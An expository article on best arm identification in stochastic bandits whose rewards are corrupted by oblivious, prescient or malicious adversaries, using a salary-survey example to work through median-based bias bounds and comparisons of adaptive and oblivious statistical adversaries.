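# Oblivious, prescient and malicious adversaries that corrupt rewards in stochastic bandits

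## Bandit problems and corrupted reward samples

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In every round, a learner picks one of k options, called arms, and observes a reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines that look alike but pay differently can find the best one only by playing. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives medical trials as the original application and lists web advertising, recommender systems and pricing among the later ones.

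The textbook bandit problem assumes that every observed reward is genuine. But survey answers, drug measurements and click records are often wrong, and sometimes someone has an interest in falsifying them. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) studied bandits in which each reward has a fixed probability of being replaced by an arbitrary false value. They defined three adversaries (oblivious, prescient and malicious) that differ in what they can see and whether they can choose which samples to corrupt.

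### Arms, pulls and two goals

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, called its base distribution, that the learner does not know. Each time the learner tries, or pulls, an arm, it receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier draws. It learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. In one of Slivkins's examples, the arms are headlines on a news site, and the reward is 1 if a visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The visitor's response to one headline does not show whether they would have clicked on another. An algorithm that settles on one headline early may therefore miss a better one, so the algorithm has to use some rounds to explore.

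What counts as success depends on what a pull costs. Where every pull matters in itself, the usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean reward of the arm pulled in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)].

With two headlines that attract 5 and 3 percent of visitors, every thousand displays of the weaker one add 20 clicks to the regret.

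In other settings only the final choice matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease with the testing of a cosmetic cream. The patients are ill, so each one who gets the worse treatment is a loss. The cosmetics firm tests its formulas before it sells anything, so trying a poor one does no more harm than trying a good one. The firm's problem is best arm identification, which means finding the best arm in as few pulls as possible.

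Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger the expected shortfall of the arm it finally recommends can be. A low-regret algorithm pulls inferior arms only a logarithmic number of times, so it gathers little evidence about them. For the recommendation to improve as fast as possible, the number of pulls of every arm must grow in proportion to the total.

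Altschuler and colleagues chose identification. False rewards in their model may be of any size, and they argue that cumulative regret is then not a reasonable thing to minimise. (Other authors keep regret as the goal and leave the false values out of the count.)

Because rewards are random, a learner can always misidentify the best arm, so identification needs a standard of success. In the fixed-confidence setting, as defined in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016), one fixes a tolerable risk δ and looks for a strategy that names a wrong arm with probability at most δ while keeping the expected number of pulls small. The learner decides when to stop. A common relaxation accepts any arm whose quality is within α of the best arm's. An algorithm that returns such an arm with probability at least 1 − δ is (α, δ)-PAC (probably approximately correct).

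Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that without corruption, on the order of (k/α²)·log(1/δ) pulls are enough for this guarantee, which matches an earlier lower bound up to constants. Halving α quadruples the number of pulls, while cutting the failure probability δ from 5 percent to 0.25 percent doubles it.

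Corruption adds an error, the unavoidable bias U, that remains even with infinitely many corrupted samples. Altschuler and colleagues require the chosen arm to be within α + U of the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, where α shrinks with more pulls.

### A survey of two departments

The 2018 paper opens with the example of Pat, an aspiring researcher who wants to join the highest-paying university department and surveys current academics to find it. Some respondents disguise their salaries for privacy. Others convert currencies incorrectly, or misread the question and give a yearly salary instead of a monthly one. Pat can choose whom to ask next after each reply, so this is a bandit problem in which the departments are arms and each questionnaire is a pull.

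A smaller version of Pat's survey, with two departments and invented numbers, lets us compare the adversaries by arithmetic. Yearly salaries are uniformly distributed between 54 and 154 thousand in department A, and between 30 and 130 thousand in department B. Each reply is false with probability 0.1. The true medians are 104 thousand and 80 thousand, so department A is the right answer by a margin of 24 thousand. Pat knows none of these salary figures in advance. Real salaries are not uniformly distributed, but assuming they are keeps the calculations short.

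### Why the median replaces the mean

For a distribution F, let F(x) be the probability that a draw is at most x. The p-quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) reaches p, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. In department A the p-quantile is 54 + 100p, so a quarter of the staff earn less than 79 and half earn less than 104. If F has a flat stretch at height one half, every point of that stretch is a median, but department A's uniform distribution has no such stretch. The empirical median of a list of numbers is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length.

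The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is a similar measure for spread. It is the median of the distances between the draws and their median, and it describes spread around the median much like the standard deviation describes spread around the mean. In department A, distances from the median of 104 are uniform between 0 and 50, so the MAD is 25 and half of the staff earn between 79 and 129. Department B has the same width, so its MAD is also 25.

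Suppose nine people in department B truthfully reply 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Both the mean and the median are 80. If the last person overlooks the words "in thousands" and writes 120,000, the mean jumps to 13,400. The median is still 80 and the empirical MAD is still 20, because both depend on the order of the values and the largest value is still the largest. If the lowest-paid respondent makes the mistake instead and writes 40,000, the median moves only one place along the list, to 90.

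A larger sample does not remove the error from the average. If a tenth of department B's replies carry some false value z, their mean converges to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × z. At z = 320 this equals 104, and department B looks as good as department A. Any higher z makes department B look better.

Discarding extreme entries does not reliably recover the true mean, because different true means can produce the same data. Suppose a tenth of department B's replies read 10,000 (ten million a year) and the rest are spread evenly over 30 to 130. The high entries may all be false, in which case the true mean is 80. Alternatively, a tenth of the staff may earn that much, and the false replies may follow the same distribution as the true ones, in which case the true mean is 1,072. The two cases produce identical data, however many replies come in. The true medians in the two cases are close, at 80 and about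 86.

An assumption about the true rewards can exclude the second case. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) ranks arms by their means against an oblivious adversary by requiring the true rewards to be sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. Even then, the data determine the mean only to within a margin. Altschuler and colleagues wanted to avoid this requirement, so they allow heavy-tailed rewards, including those from a Cauchy distribution, which has a median and a MAD but no mean.

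Even when rewards have known limits, corruption can shift their mean substantially. Altschuler and colleagues point out that if academic salaries in a survey can lie anywhere between zero and a million dollars, corruption at a rate of 0.1 can still shift the mean by roughly 100,000 dollars, which may obscure what the survey was meant to measure.

The median can also fail. If half of a department's staff earn 40 and the other half earn 140, a few false replies are enough to move the median from one salary to the other. It works well when many true values lie close to it, as they do in both departments of the example.

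### The observation equation

Altschuler and colleagues describe each observed sample with one equation:

X = (1 − D)Y + DZ.

- Y is the true reward, which the arm would have shown without corruption. It follows the arm's base distribution F.
- D is the corruption indicator, equal to 1 when the sample is corrupted and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 with probability ε, the contamination rate.
- Z is the planted value. The model places no limit on its size, and its distribution may change from arm to arm and from round to round.
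- X is what the learner sees.

When D is 0 the second term vanishes and X equals Y. When D is 1 the first term vanishes and X equals Z. Here are five invented replies from the salary survey, with planted values that make department A look poor and department B look rich:

| Pull | Department | True salary Y | Indicator D | Planted value Z | Reply X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 97 | 0 | 5 | 97 |
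| 2 | B | 61 | 0 | 900 | 61 |
| 3 | B | 118 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | A | 141 | 0 | 5 | 141 |
| 5 | A | 72 | 0 | 5 | 72 |

Pat sees the department and the last column but not the indicator, so Pat cannot simply delete the corrupted rows. A corrupted value also may not stand out. For example, if the third reply had been 125, it would not have looked odd.

If Y, D and Z are independent, X follows the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG, where G is the distribution of the planted value. Peter Huber introduced this contamination model into robust statistics in 1964. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites two bandit papers from 2024 that analyse unbounded corruption of this kind.

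The rate ε is the probability that each sample is corrupted, so the number of corrupted samples in a data set is random, as *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* notes. At ε = 0.1, a survey of 100 replies contains ten false ones on average, and about 94 percent of such surveys contain between 5 and 15.

Small samples are risky even for the median. The probability that at least two of three replies are false is 2.8 percent, and the adversary can then set the median to any value. With fifteen replies, the chance of a false majority falls to about 3 in 100,000. Larger samples give this protection only if ε is below one half, as the model assumes. Above one half, false replies would eventually form the majority, and the adversary could again control the median.

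### What the adversary may know and choose

The equation fixes how often corruption happens but leaves open how Y, D and Z relate to one another, which is where the three adversaries differ. "Adversary" refers to the worst case, so it covers a deliberate hacker as well as careless respondents whose errors happen to do as much harm as the rules allow.

Oblivious and prescient adversaries differ in what their planted values may depend on. An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of its planted values in advance. A prescient adversary may choose the values knowing every true reward and every corruption indicator, past and future. In a salary survey, a respondent who hits keys at random produces a value Z that is unrelated to the true salary Y. One who gives a monthly figure instead of a yearly one produces Y/12, so Z depends on Y. An intruder with access to the whole file could choose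 each false entry after seeing all the other entries, including those the learner has not yet requested, since the data may exist in full before the learner sees any of it.

The adversaries also differ in whether corruption can depend on the true reward. If people misreport by accident, high and low salaries are equally likely to be affected, so whether a reply is corrupted (D) is independent of the true salary (Y). If well-paid people are more likely to hide their salaries, false replies replace high salaries more often than low ones. The overall rate of false replies can still be one in ten, and the true salaries are unchanged. Probabilists call this coupling, meaning that two random quantities depend on each other while each keeps its own distribution. The malicious adversary knows everything the prescient one does, and only it may couple D with Y.

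Finally, a model must specify which dependencies it allows across arms and rounds. A faulty form might spoil the replies of both departments on the same day, or one false reply might make the next more likely. Altschuler and colleagues allow the first kind of dependence under all three adversaries. They rule out the second by assuming that, for any one arm, the pairs (Y, D) are independent from round to round.

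## The oblivious adversary, which fixes its corruption in advance

The oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of its corrupted rewards before the first pull. It is the weakest of the three adversaries and can model unintentional faults, such as an instrument that occasionally misreads. It can still hide a real difference between two arms, even from a learner with unlimited data.

### The definition and Huber's mixture

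Altschuler and colleagues call an adversary oblivious if it meets two conditions for every arm:

- The triples (Y, D, Z) from different rounds are independent of one another.

- Within each round, Y and D are independent.

These conditions fix the form of what the learner sees. An observed reward X can be at most x in two ways: the sample is genuine and Y is at most x, or the sample is false and Z is at most x. The genuine case contributes (1 − ε)F(x), because D is independent of Y. The false case contributes εG(x), where G is the distribution of the planted value in corrupted rounds. Together,

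P(X ≤ x) = (1 − ε)F(x) + εG(x).

This is Huber's 1964 contamination model, except that G may differ from arm to arm and from round to round. The replies from a single department are therefore independent but no longer identically distributed, whereas standard bandit algorithms assume that they are identically distributed.

Other papers describe the same mixture in different terms. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, 2022) attributes the false rewards to a "history-independent adversary or Nature". *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and Basu, 2023) calls the mixture unbounded stochastic corruption. Both papers study regret rather than best arm identification.

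The formal conditions are looser than the description in words. An adversary that chooses its distributions in advance should know nothing about individual salaries, yet neither condition stops Z from depending on Y within the same round. A respondent who reports a monthly salary, Y/12, therefore meets the formal definition of oblivious. Bozgan and Tekin (2022), in *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback*, extend the model to arms with several kinds of reward. They say that the oblivious adversary does not know the true rewards or which rounds are corrupted, but their formal conditions also allow Z to depend on Y within a round.

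A link between Z and Y does no harm, because each reply shows either Y or Z and never both. In department A, where salaries run from 54 to 154 thousand, monthly figures are uniform between 4.5 and 12.8 thousand. A respondent who ignored their own salary and wrote down a random number from that range would produce replies with the same distribution. G absorbs any link between Z and Y, and the derivation above doesn't require them to be independent.

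It did need D and Y to be independent. If well-paid people were more likely to give false replies, the genuine replies would no longer follow F, because they would contain too few high salaries. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, call data "contaminated" if the errors are independent of the true values and "corrupted" if they may depend on them. The malicious adversary produces corrupted data in this sense and can cause a larger bias.

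### What unlimited data cannot settle

Altschuler and colleagues show the difficulty with a base distribution F that is uniform on [−1, 1]. Suppose the adversary spreads its planted values evenly over two strips, one on each side of this interval, each of width c = ε/(1 − ε) (about 0.11 when ε = 0.1). The strips then have the same density as the middle, so the observed rewards are uniform on [−1 − c, 1 + c].

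The true distribution could also be shifted left or right by any amount up to c and still fit inside the observed range. If the planted values fill the rest of that range, the observed rewards are again uniform on [−1 − c, 1 + c]. The true median could therefore be anywhere between −c and c, and no number of samples would let the learner tell where.

Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified because the data confine it to an interval but cannot show where in the interval it lies. Altschuler and colleagues compare the problem to a survey that asks people only for the decade of their birth, which cannot give the exact median age even if everyone answers.

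In the uniform example, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median. The true value could be −c or c, so any estimate is wrong by at least c in one of the two cases, and the observed median of 0 is wrong by at most c. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber with the more general result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among equivariant estimators of location. An estimator is equivariant if shifting every observation by the same amount also shifts the estimate by that amount.

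### How far the median can move

Lemma 1 in the paper by Altschuler and colleagues gives the exact worst case for any base distribution. Write

s = ε/(2(1 − ε)).

Whatever the planted values are, the observed median lies between the (½ − s)-quantile and the (½ + s)-quantile of F, and the adversary can push it to either end. (If F is flat at one of these heights, the lemma takes the end of the flat stretch farther from the median.)

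Counting replies shows where s comes from. If exactly 100 of 1,000 replies are false and all of them are higher than any genuine salary, the 500th reply from the bottom is the 500th of the 900 genuine salaries, which is the 55.6th percentile instead of the 50th. If the false replies are all lower than any genuine salary, they fill the first 100 places, so the 500th reply is the 400th genuine salary, at the 44.4th percentile.

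To prove that no choice of G can raise the median any further:

1. Take any x above the (½ + s)-quantile of F. Then F(x) is greater than ½ + s, which simplifies to 1/(2(1 − ε)).
2. The observed distribution at x is (1 − ε)F(x) + εG(x). Since G(x) cannot be negative, this is at least (1 − ε)F(x), which is more than one half.
3. More than half of the observed distribution therefore lies at or below x, so the observed median cannot be above x. This holds for every x above the quantile, so the median cannot exceed the quantile itself.

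The proof for the downward direction is the same except that it uses G(x) ≤ 1 in place of G(x) ≥ 0.

The adversary gains nothing by exaggerating. In department A, the 55.6th percentile is 109.6 thousand, so a false reply of 110 thousand raises the median as much as one of 900 thousand.

### From percentiles to thousands

Lemma 1 measures the shift in percentiles. The equivalent change in salary depends on how many people earn close to the median, that is, on how steeply F rises there.

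Altschuler and colleagues therefore assume that F has a unique median and rises at some minimum rate around it:

F(x₂) − F(x₁) ≥ (x₂ − x₁)/(B·m₂)

for all x₁ < x₂ in a range of quantiles around the median. Here m₂ is the median absolute deviation (MAD) of F, and B is a constant that says how flat F may be. A larger B permits a flatter F. Because the formula includes m₂, B stays the same if Pat converts all salaries from dollars to euros.

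The bias follows in one step. Let m be the true median and q the point to which the adversary has pushed the observed one. By Lemma 1, F rises by at most s between them. By the assumption, it rises by at least |q − m|/(B·m₂). So |q − m| is at most B·m₂·s, and this is the unavoidable bias:

U = B·m₂·ε/(2(1 − ε)).

The assumption has to hold between the (½ − s)-quantile and the (½ + s)-quantile of F, because corruption can shift the median to either end of that range. At ε = 0.1, the range runs from the 44.4th to the 55.6th percentile. F can have any shape outside it.

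For a uniform distribution, B is 4. Departments A and B both have a MAD of 25 thousand, so B·m₂ is 100 thousand, and at ε = 0.1 each median can move by 100 × 0.0556, or about 5.6 thousand. Uniform distributions attain the bound exactly. If a department had the same MAD but bell-shaped salaries, its median would move by at most 5.2 thousand. With Cauchy-distributed salaries, it would move by at most 4.4 thousand, despite their heavy tails.

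Light tails, however, do not guarantee a small bias. Bozgan and Tekin derive a bound on the bias that holds for every sub-Gaussian distribution, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 2.45σ, where σ is the sub-Gaussian scale. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true figure is 0.14σ. The general bound is much weaker because a sub-Gaussian distribution may be flat at its median, like the salaries in the department where half the staff earn 40 and half earn 140.

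*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* argues that the assumption is too restrictive. It lists heavy-tailed continuous rewards among the excluded cases, but not all of them are excluded, since the Cauchy distribution satisfies the assumption. The objection is sound for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If 5 percent of visitors click one headline and 3 percent click another, both headlines have a median reward of 0, so the median cannot rank them even if every click record is genuine.

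### When the two departments become indistinguishable

To mislead Pat, the adversary plants low values in department A and high values in department B. The table shows, in thousands, how far the adversary can bring the medians together if Pat has unlimited replies. With fewer replies, Pat also faces sampling error.

| Contamination rate ε | Lowest observed median in A | Highest observed median in B | Remaining difference |
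|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 80 | 24 |
| 5% | 101.4 | 82.6 | 19 |
| 10% | 98.4 | 85.6 | 13 |
| 15% | 95.2 | 88.8 | 6 |
| 19.4% | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| 25% | 87.3 | 96.7 | −9 |

Altschuler and colleagues call the remaining difference the effective gap. It is the true gap minus the unavoidable biases of both arms, here 24 − 2U, in thousands. It reaches zero at U = 12, where s = 0.12 and ε = 24/124, or about 19.4 percent.

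At that rate the adversary can make the two departments' replies identical in distribution, not just in median. If the false replies are uniform between 30 and 54 in department A and between 130 and 154 in department B, then the replies from both departments are uniform between 30 and 154, and no statistic can separate them. Pat would see the same replies if B, rather than A, paid 24 thousand more, and so can only guess which pays more. Bozgan and Tekin prove a corresponding limit for arms with several kinds of reward, showing that one arm can be worse than another by almost 2U in every kind without the learner being able to detect it.

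The bias grows faster as the rate of false replies rises. At low rates, each additional percentage point moves department A's median by about 500. At ε = 0.4 the total shift is 33,000, and at ε = 0.5 it has no limit. In robust statistics, this last rate is called the breakdown point of the median.

### What Pat can conclude from the replies

Lemma 1 describes what the learner might observe, given the true distribution. Pat has the reverse problem of working out what the truth might be from the replies, which Horowitz and Manski solve. If at most a fraction ε of the data is false and errors occur independently of the true values, the true median lies between the (1 − ε)/2-quantile and the (1 + ε)/2-quantile of the observed data. At ε = 0.1, these are the 45th and 55th percentiles. If the false tenth consists of the highest values, deleting it leaves the lowest 90 percent, whose median is the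 45th percentile of the full data. If it consists of the lowest values, the median of the remaining data is the 55th percentile.

Suppose that a tenth of the replies are false, with very low values in department A and very high ones in department B. Pat would find a range of 92.9 to 104 for A's true median and 80 to 91.1 for B's. These ranges do not overlap, so a large enough survey would prove that A pays better. With 15 percent false replies, the ranges become 86.4 to 104 and 80 to 97.6. The observed medians are still in the right order, but the ranges now overlap, so the replies alone no longer prove that A's true median is higher.

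Pat has to get ε, or at least an upper bound on it, from a source other than the replies, because any set of replies is consistent with there being no errors. Horowitz and Manski quote an estimate by the statistician Frank Hampel and colleagues that gross errors usually make up 1 to 10 percent of routine data, so the survey's rate of one in ten would be at the high end of normal.

### The same contamination in every arm

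The adversary in the table had to treat the two departments differently to reverse the order of their medians. It could not have done so if the false replies in both departments followed the same distribution G. At every salary x, the share of staff earning at most x is no larger in department A than in department B. Adding εG(x) to both sides preserves this inequality, so A's observed median is still at least as high as B's.

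If a tenth of the replies in each department are replaced with 900, the medians rise to 109.6 and 85.6, and the difference is still 24. Using the same false reply in both departments does the most harm when that reply lies between the two medians. If the false replies are all 92, A's median falls to 98.4 and B's rises to 85.6, which narrows the difference to 12.8 but keeps the order. If at least 19.4 percent of the replies in each department are replaced with 92, the medians tie at 92.

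Altschuler and colleagues state that common contamination preserves the order of the medians, but this requires a condition on the arms that they do not give. The claim holds for A and B because their distributions have the same shape and differ only in position, but it can fail for departments with different spreads. Suppose salaries are uniformly distributed between 94 and 114 thousand in department C and between 52 and 152 thousand in department D. C has the higher median, 104 against 102. If errors turn a tenth of the replies in both departments into 900, C's median rises by only 1.1 thousand because its salaries lie close together, while D's rises by 5.6 thousand. The observed medians are then 105.1 for C and 107.6 for D, so Pat wrongly picks D even though the errors were the same in both departments.

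## The prescient adversary, which sees all the data

Unlike the oblivious adversary, the prescient adversary sees all the true rewards before it chooses its false values, but it still cannot choose which rewards to corrupt. The extra knowledge does not increase the bias it can cause in the median, though it makes a large difference in some other statistical tasks.

### What the planted values may depend on

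Altschuler and colleagues keep the oblivious adversary's conditions on Y and D. For every arm, the pairs (Y, D) are independent across rounds, and Y and D are independent within a round. The only change is that the planted value Z may now depend on every true reward, every indicator and every other planted value, for all arms and all rounds, including future ones.

An intruder who opened a file of 1,000 replies to Pat's survey would find about 100 randomly chosen entries marked for replacement and could write anything into them.

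Each reply on its own still follows Huber's mixture, but the replies from one department may no longer be independent. For example, the intruder could plant 900 in every marked entry if the genuine replies from department B happen to run high, and 5 otherwise. The false replies would then be all high or all low, so a theorem that assumes independent observations would not apply.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) describes an older model, the "malicious noise" that Leslie Valiant defined in 1985. When this adversary plants a value, it knows the earlier samples but not the later ones, so despite its name it is weaker than the prescient adversary. It also does not choose which samples to corrupt.

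### Foreseeing the learner's pulls

The learner's algorithm does not appear in the definition, but the definition allows any rule for computing Z from the listed variables, including one that runs a copy of the learner's program.

If the program is deterministic, the replies so far determine the next pull. A prescient adversary knows the true rewards and the indicators and sets the planted values, so it can work out every reply and every pull before the survey begins. It can also try many sets of planted values on its copy of the program and keep the most harmful set. The algorithms that Altschuler and colleagues propose are deterministic, so a prescient adversary can predict all their pulls.

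A randomised learner also tosses coins, and Z cannot depend on the results. Suppose Pat tosses a coin before each questionnaire to decide which department to ask. The adversary knows what either department would answer in the seventh round, but not which one Pat will ask. It can only calculate how likely each sequence of pulls is.

### Lemma 6 and its proof

Lemma 6 in the paper by Altschuler and colleagues limits the error of the empirical median when a prescient adversary has corrupted a fixed number n of replies from one arm. As before, let s = ε/(2(1 − ε)), and let

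e = √(2·log(2/δ)/n),

with the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical median lies between the (½ − s − e)-quantile and the (½ + s + e)-quantile of F. The sample has to be large enough to keep this range within the part of F that the assumptions control. If F rises at the minimum rate assumed earlier, the error is at most

U + B·m₂·e,

where U is the same unavoidable bias as for the oblivious adversary. The second term is sampling error.

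The proof avoids the dependence among the replies by never looking at the planted values. For the upward direction:

1. Let q be the quantile of F at height ½ + s + a, where a is a small margin. The aim is to show that the empirical median is unlikely to reach q.
2. Flag a reply if it is false or if the true salary is at least q. An unflagged reply is genuine and below q, so the number of replies at or above q cannot exceed the number of flags, whatever the adversary planted.
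3. Because D and Y are independent, the probability of a flag is ε + (1 − ε)(½ − s − a), which simplifies to ½ − (1 − ε)a. This is slightly less than one half.
4. Each flag depends only on the pair (Y, D) of its own round, and these pairs are independent. The flags are therefore independent, even if the replies are not.
5. If the empirical median is q or more, at least half of the replies are at or above q, so at least half carry flags. The share of flags must then exceed its expected value by at least (1 − ε)a.
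6. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent variables between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by h or more. The limit is exp(−2nh²). With h = (1 − ε)a, one can choose a so that this equals δ/2.

The same argument with low values covers the downward direction. Adding the two failure probabilities gives δ.

Suppose Pat has 1,000 replies from department B, a tenth of them are false on average, and δ is 5 percent. The margin a is then 0.048, and q is 90.3 thousand. About 39.7 percent of B's staff earn at least that much, so a reply carries a flag with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.397, or about 0.457. Pat should expect about 457 flags, and the median can reach 90.3 thousand only if there are at least 500. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of 500 or more flags is at most 2.5 percent (the exact figure is well under 1 percent).

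With 100 replies, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 100.6 thousand, and with 10,000 replies it gives 87.1 thousand. As the sample grows, the limit approaches 85.6 thousand, the highest median that an oblivious adversary can produce with unlimited replies. The margin e in the lemma is somewhat larger than a, because Altschuler and colleagues rounded a up to a simpler expression that doesn't contain ε.

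### Why foresight does not increase the bias

Step 2 counts every false reply as falling on the harmful side. An oblivious adversary can achieve this by planting 900 every time. Raising a planted value never lowers the median, so for any given set of true salaries and indicators, no other choice of false replies produces a higher median than planting 900 every time. The prescient adversary therefore cannot do better, even though it knows the whole data set.

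A prescient adversary can look at the genuine replies first and push the median whichever way chance has already moved it, whereas an oblivious adversary that plants high values in department B relies on the genuine replies also running high. The probability of missing the true median by more than a given amount can therefore be up to twice as large as under the more harmful of the two fixed strategies, planting only high values or only low ones. Lemma 6 allows for this by adding the failure probabilities of both directions.

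The required number of replies increases only a little, because it depends on the failure probability δ only through its logarithm. At δ = 5 percent, replacing log(1/δ) with log(2/δ) raises the number by 23 percent, however large the survey.

Altschuler and colleagues conclude that identifying the best arm takes the same number of pulls against the prescient adversary as against the oblivious one, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. They prove that their algorithms succeed against the prescient adversary, and that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer pulls even against the oblivious one.

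### A statistic that foresight can control

Other statistics are more vulnerable. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. For a long series, it accepts about 1 percent of the time. An oblivious adversary can change the expected number of heads, but it cannot control the last two digits of the count, which still depend on the genuine tosses.

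An adversary that sees the tosses can control how many 1s the data contains. If a tenth of 10,000 entries are false, it has about 1,000 entries to fill. It counts the 1s among the genuine entries, then sets between 0 and 99 of its own entries to 1 so that the total is a multiple of 100, and the program accepts almost every time.

Changing one entry can reverse this program's answer, but it moves the median by at most one place in the sorted list. Blanc and colleagues proved that seeing the sample gives an adversary essentially no advantage against statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages within some tolerance, such as the share of replies below a given salary. A learner can find a median this way, by estimating the share of replies below one salary after another.

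### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

Blanc and colleagues also asked whether any algorithm that works against an oblivious adversary can be modified to work against an adaptive one, their term for an adversary that sees the sample before corrupting it. They proved that it can if the adversary only adds false points, and Blanc and Valiant extended the result to every standard type of corruption.

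These results, and the comparisons in the rest of this section, concern samples of a fixed size. The learner requests all its observations at once and then computes an answer, whereas in a bandit problem each observation can affect which arm the learner pulls next. Blanc and colleagues point out that in such online settings "adaptive" usually means instead that the adversary responds to the algorithm's earlier behaviour.

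The modification is simple. If the original algorithm uses n samples, the learner does the following:

1. Request a larger sample of m observations, which the adversary inspects and corrupts.
2. Draw n of them at random, without replacement.
3. Run the original algorithm on those n and ignore the rest.

In the coin-toss example, the adversary can still make the number of ones in the full sample a multiple of 100. But it cannot foresee which entries the learner will draw, so it cannot control the count in the subsample. This protection depends on the learner's private randomness, so a deterministic algorithm doesn't have it.

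Blanc and Valiant proved that a sample of size

m = O(n⁴·(ln v)²/τ⁴)

is enough. Here v is the largest number of values that the adversary could give any one observation, and τ is the permitted discrepancy. For any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, the highest probability of a yes that the adaptive adversary can bring about differs by at most τ from the highest that the oblivious one can.

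The increase is polynomial but steep. If salaries are whole dollar amounts up to a million, (ln v)² is about 191. For n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives roughly 200 trillion replies, ignoring the unspecified constant. The theorem therefore shows how the two adversaries compare in principle, but it doesn't help Pat decide how many people to survey. A bandit learner that subsampled would also waste most of its pulls.

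The proof must cover adaptive adversaries that no fixed corruption can imitate. Suppose an adversary may change half of a series of coin tosses, and turns them all into whichever result was more common. The learner then sees only zeros half of the time and only ones the other half. No single oblivious strategy produces this, but a random choice between the oblivious strategies "all zeros" and "all ones" does. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, such a random choice among oblivious strategies can approximate any adaptive adversary. On average, the random choice does no more harm than the most harmful strategy in the mixture, so the adaptive adversary has almost no advantage over an oblivious one.

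Many of the adaptive adversaries in this theorem are stronger than the prescient one, because they also choose which observations to change. In one special case, which Blanc and Valiant call the binomial adversary, the number of false observations is random, and the adversary chooses their values after seeing the genuine ones. This is the same as the prescient adversary on a single arm, apart from the order of the observations.

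This case is easier to handle because the values the adversary could plant do not depend on the genuine data. The earlier proof by Blanc and colleagues uses this fact. Any one fixed set of planted values is very unlikely to do much more damage than an oblivious adversary could. After subsampling, only a limited number of sets differ meaningfully, so it is also unlikely that any of them does that much damage.

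### Tasks in which foresight costs more samples

An adversary gains very little from seeing the data when the learner only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the sample. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that an adaptive adversary with contamination rate ε is about as powerful as an oblivious one with a slightly higher rate. Against an adaptive adversary at 10 percent, the learner needs at most a constant multiple of the samples it would need against an oblivious adversary at 10.1 percent. The slightly higher rate can matter, though, because they also found pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in ε raises the required number of samples by a polynomial factor.

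Foresight matters more in Gaussian mean testing. The learner receives points in d-dimensional space and must decide whether they come from a standard bell-shaped distribution centred at zero or from one whose centre is at least a distance r away. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, determined the necessary number of samples up to logarithmic factors:

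- Against an adaptive adversary, it is the larger of √d/r² and dε²/r⁴.

- Against an oblivious adversary, it is the largest of three terms: √d/r², dε³/r⁴, and the smaller of d^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/r^(8/3) and dε/r².

When r and ε are both close to 1/√d, these expressions are about d² for the adaptive adversary and d^(3/2) for the oblivious one. A test that requires n samples against the oblivious adversary therefore requires about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. In 10,000 dimensions, the adaptive adversary raises the number of samples from on the order of one million to 100 million.

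Geometry helps to explain the gap. The random errors of the genuine points add up to a vector in an unpredictable direction. An oblivious adversary has to choose its own direction in advance, and in many dimensions that choice is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the total error, so the adversary can do little to reinforce it. An adversary that sees the points can place its false ones along the same line as the error. Salaries have only two directions, up and down, which is why foresight at most doubles the failure probability of the median.

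Canonne and colleagues showed that the gap remains even if the adaptive adversary may only add points, so it does not come from choosing which genuine points to remove. They found no gap in estimating the mean, which needs on the order of d/r² samples against either adversary. The gap also seems to disappear for fast algorithms. The test that needs fewer samples against the oblivious adversary includes a step too slow to compute in high dimensions, and a large class of efficient tests needs as many samples against the oblivious adversary as against the adaptive one.

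Blanc and Valiant give a simpler task with a larger gap. Each sample is drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of the numbers 1 to M, and the learner must estimate the size of that subset to within a constant factor. Numbers repeat sooner if the subset is small, so the learner can use repeats to estimate its size.

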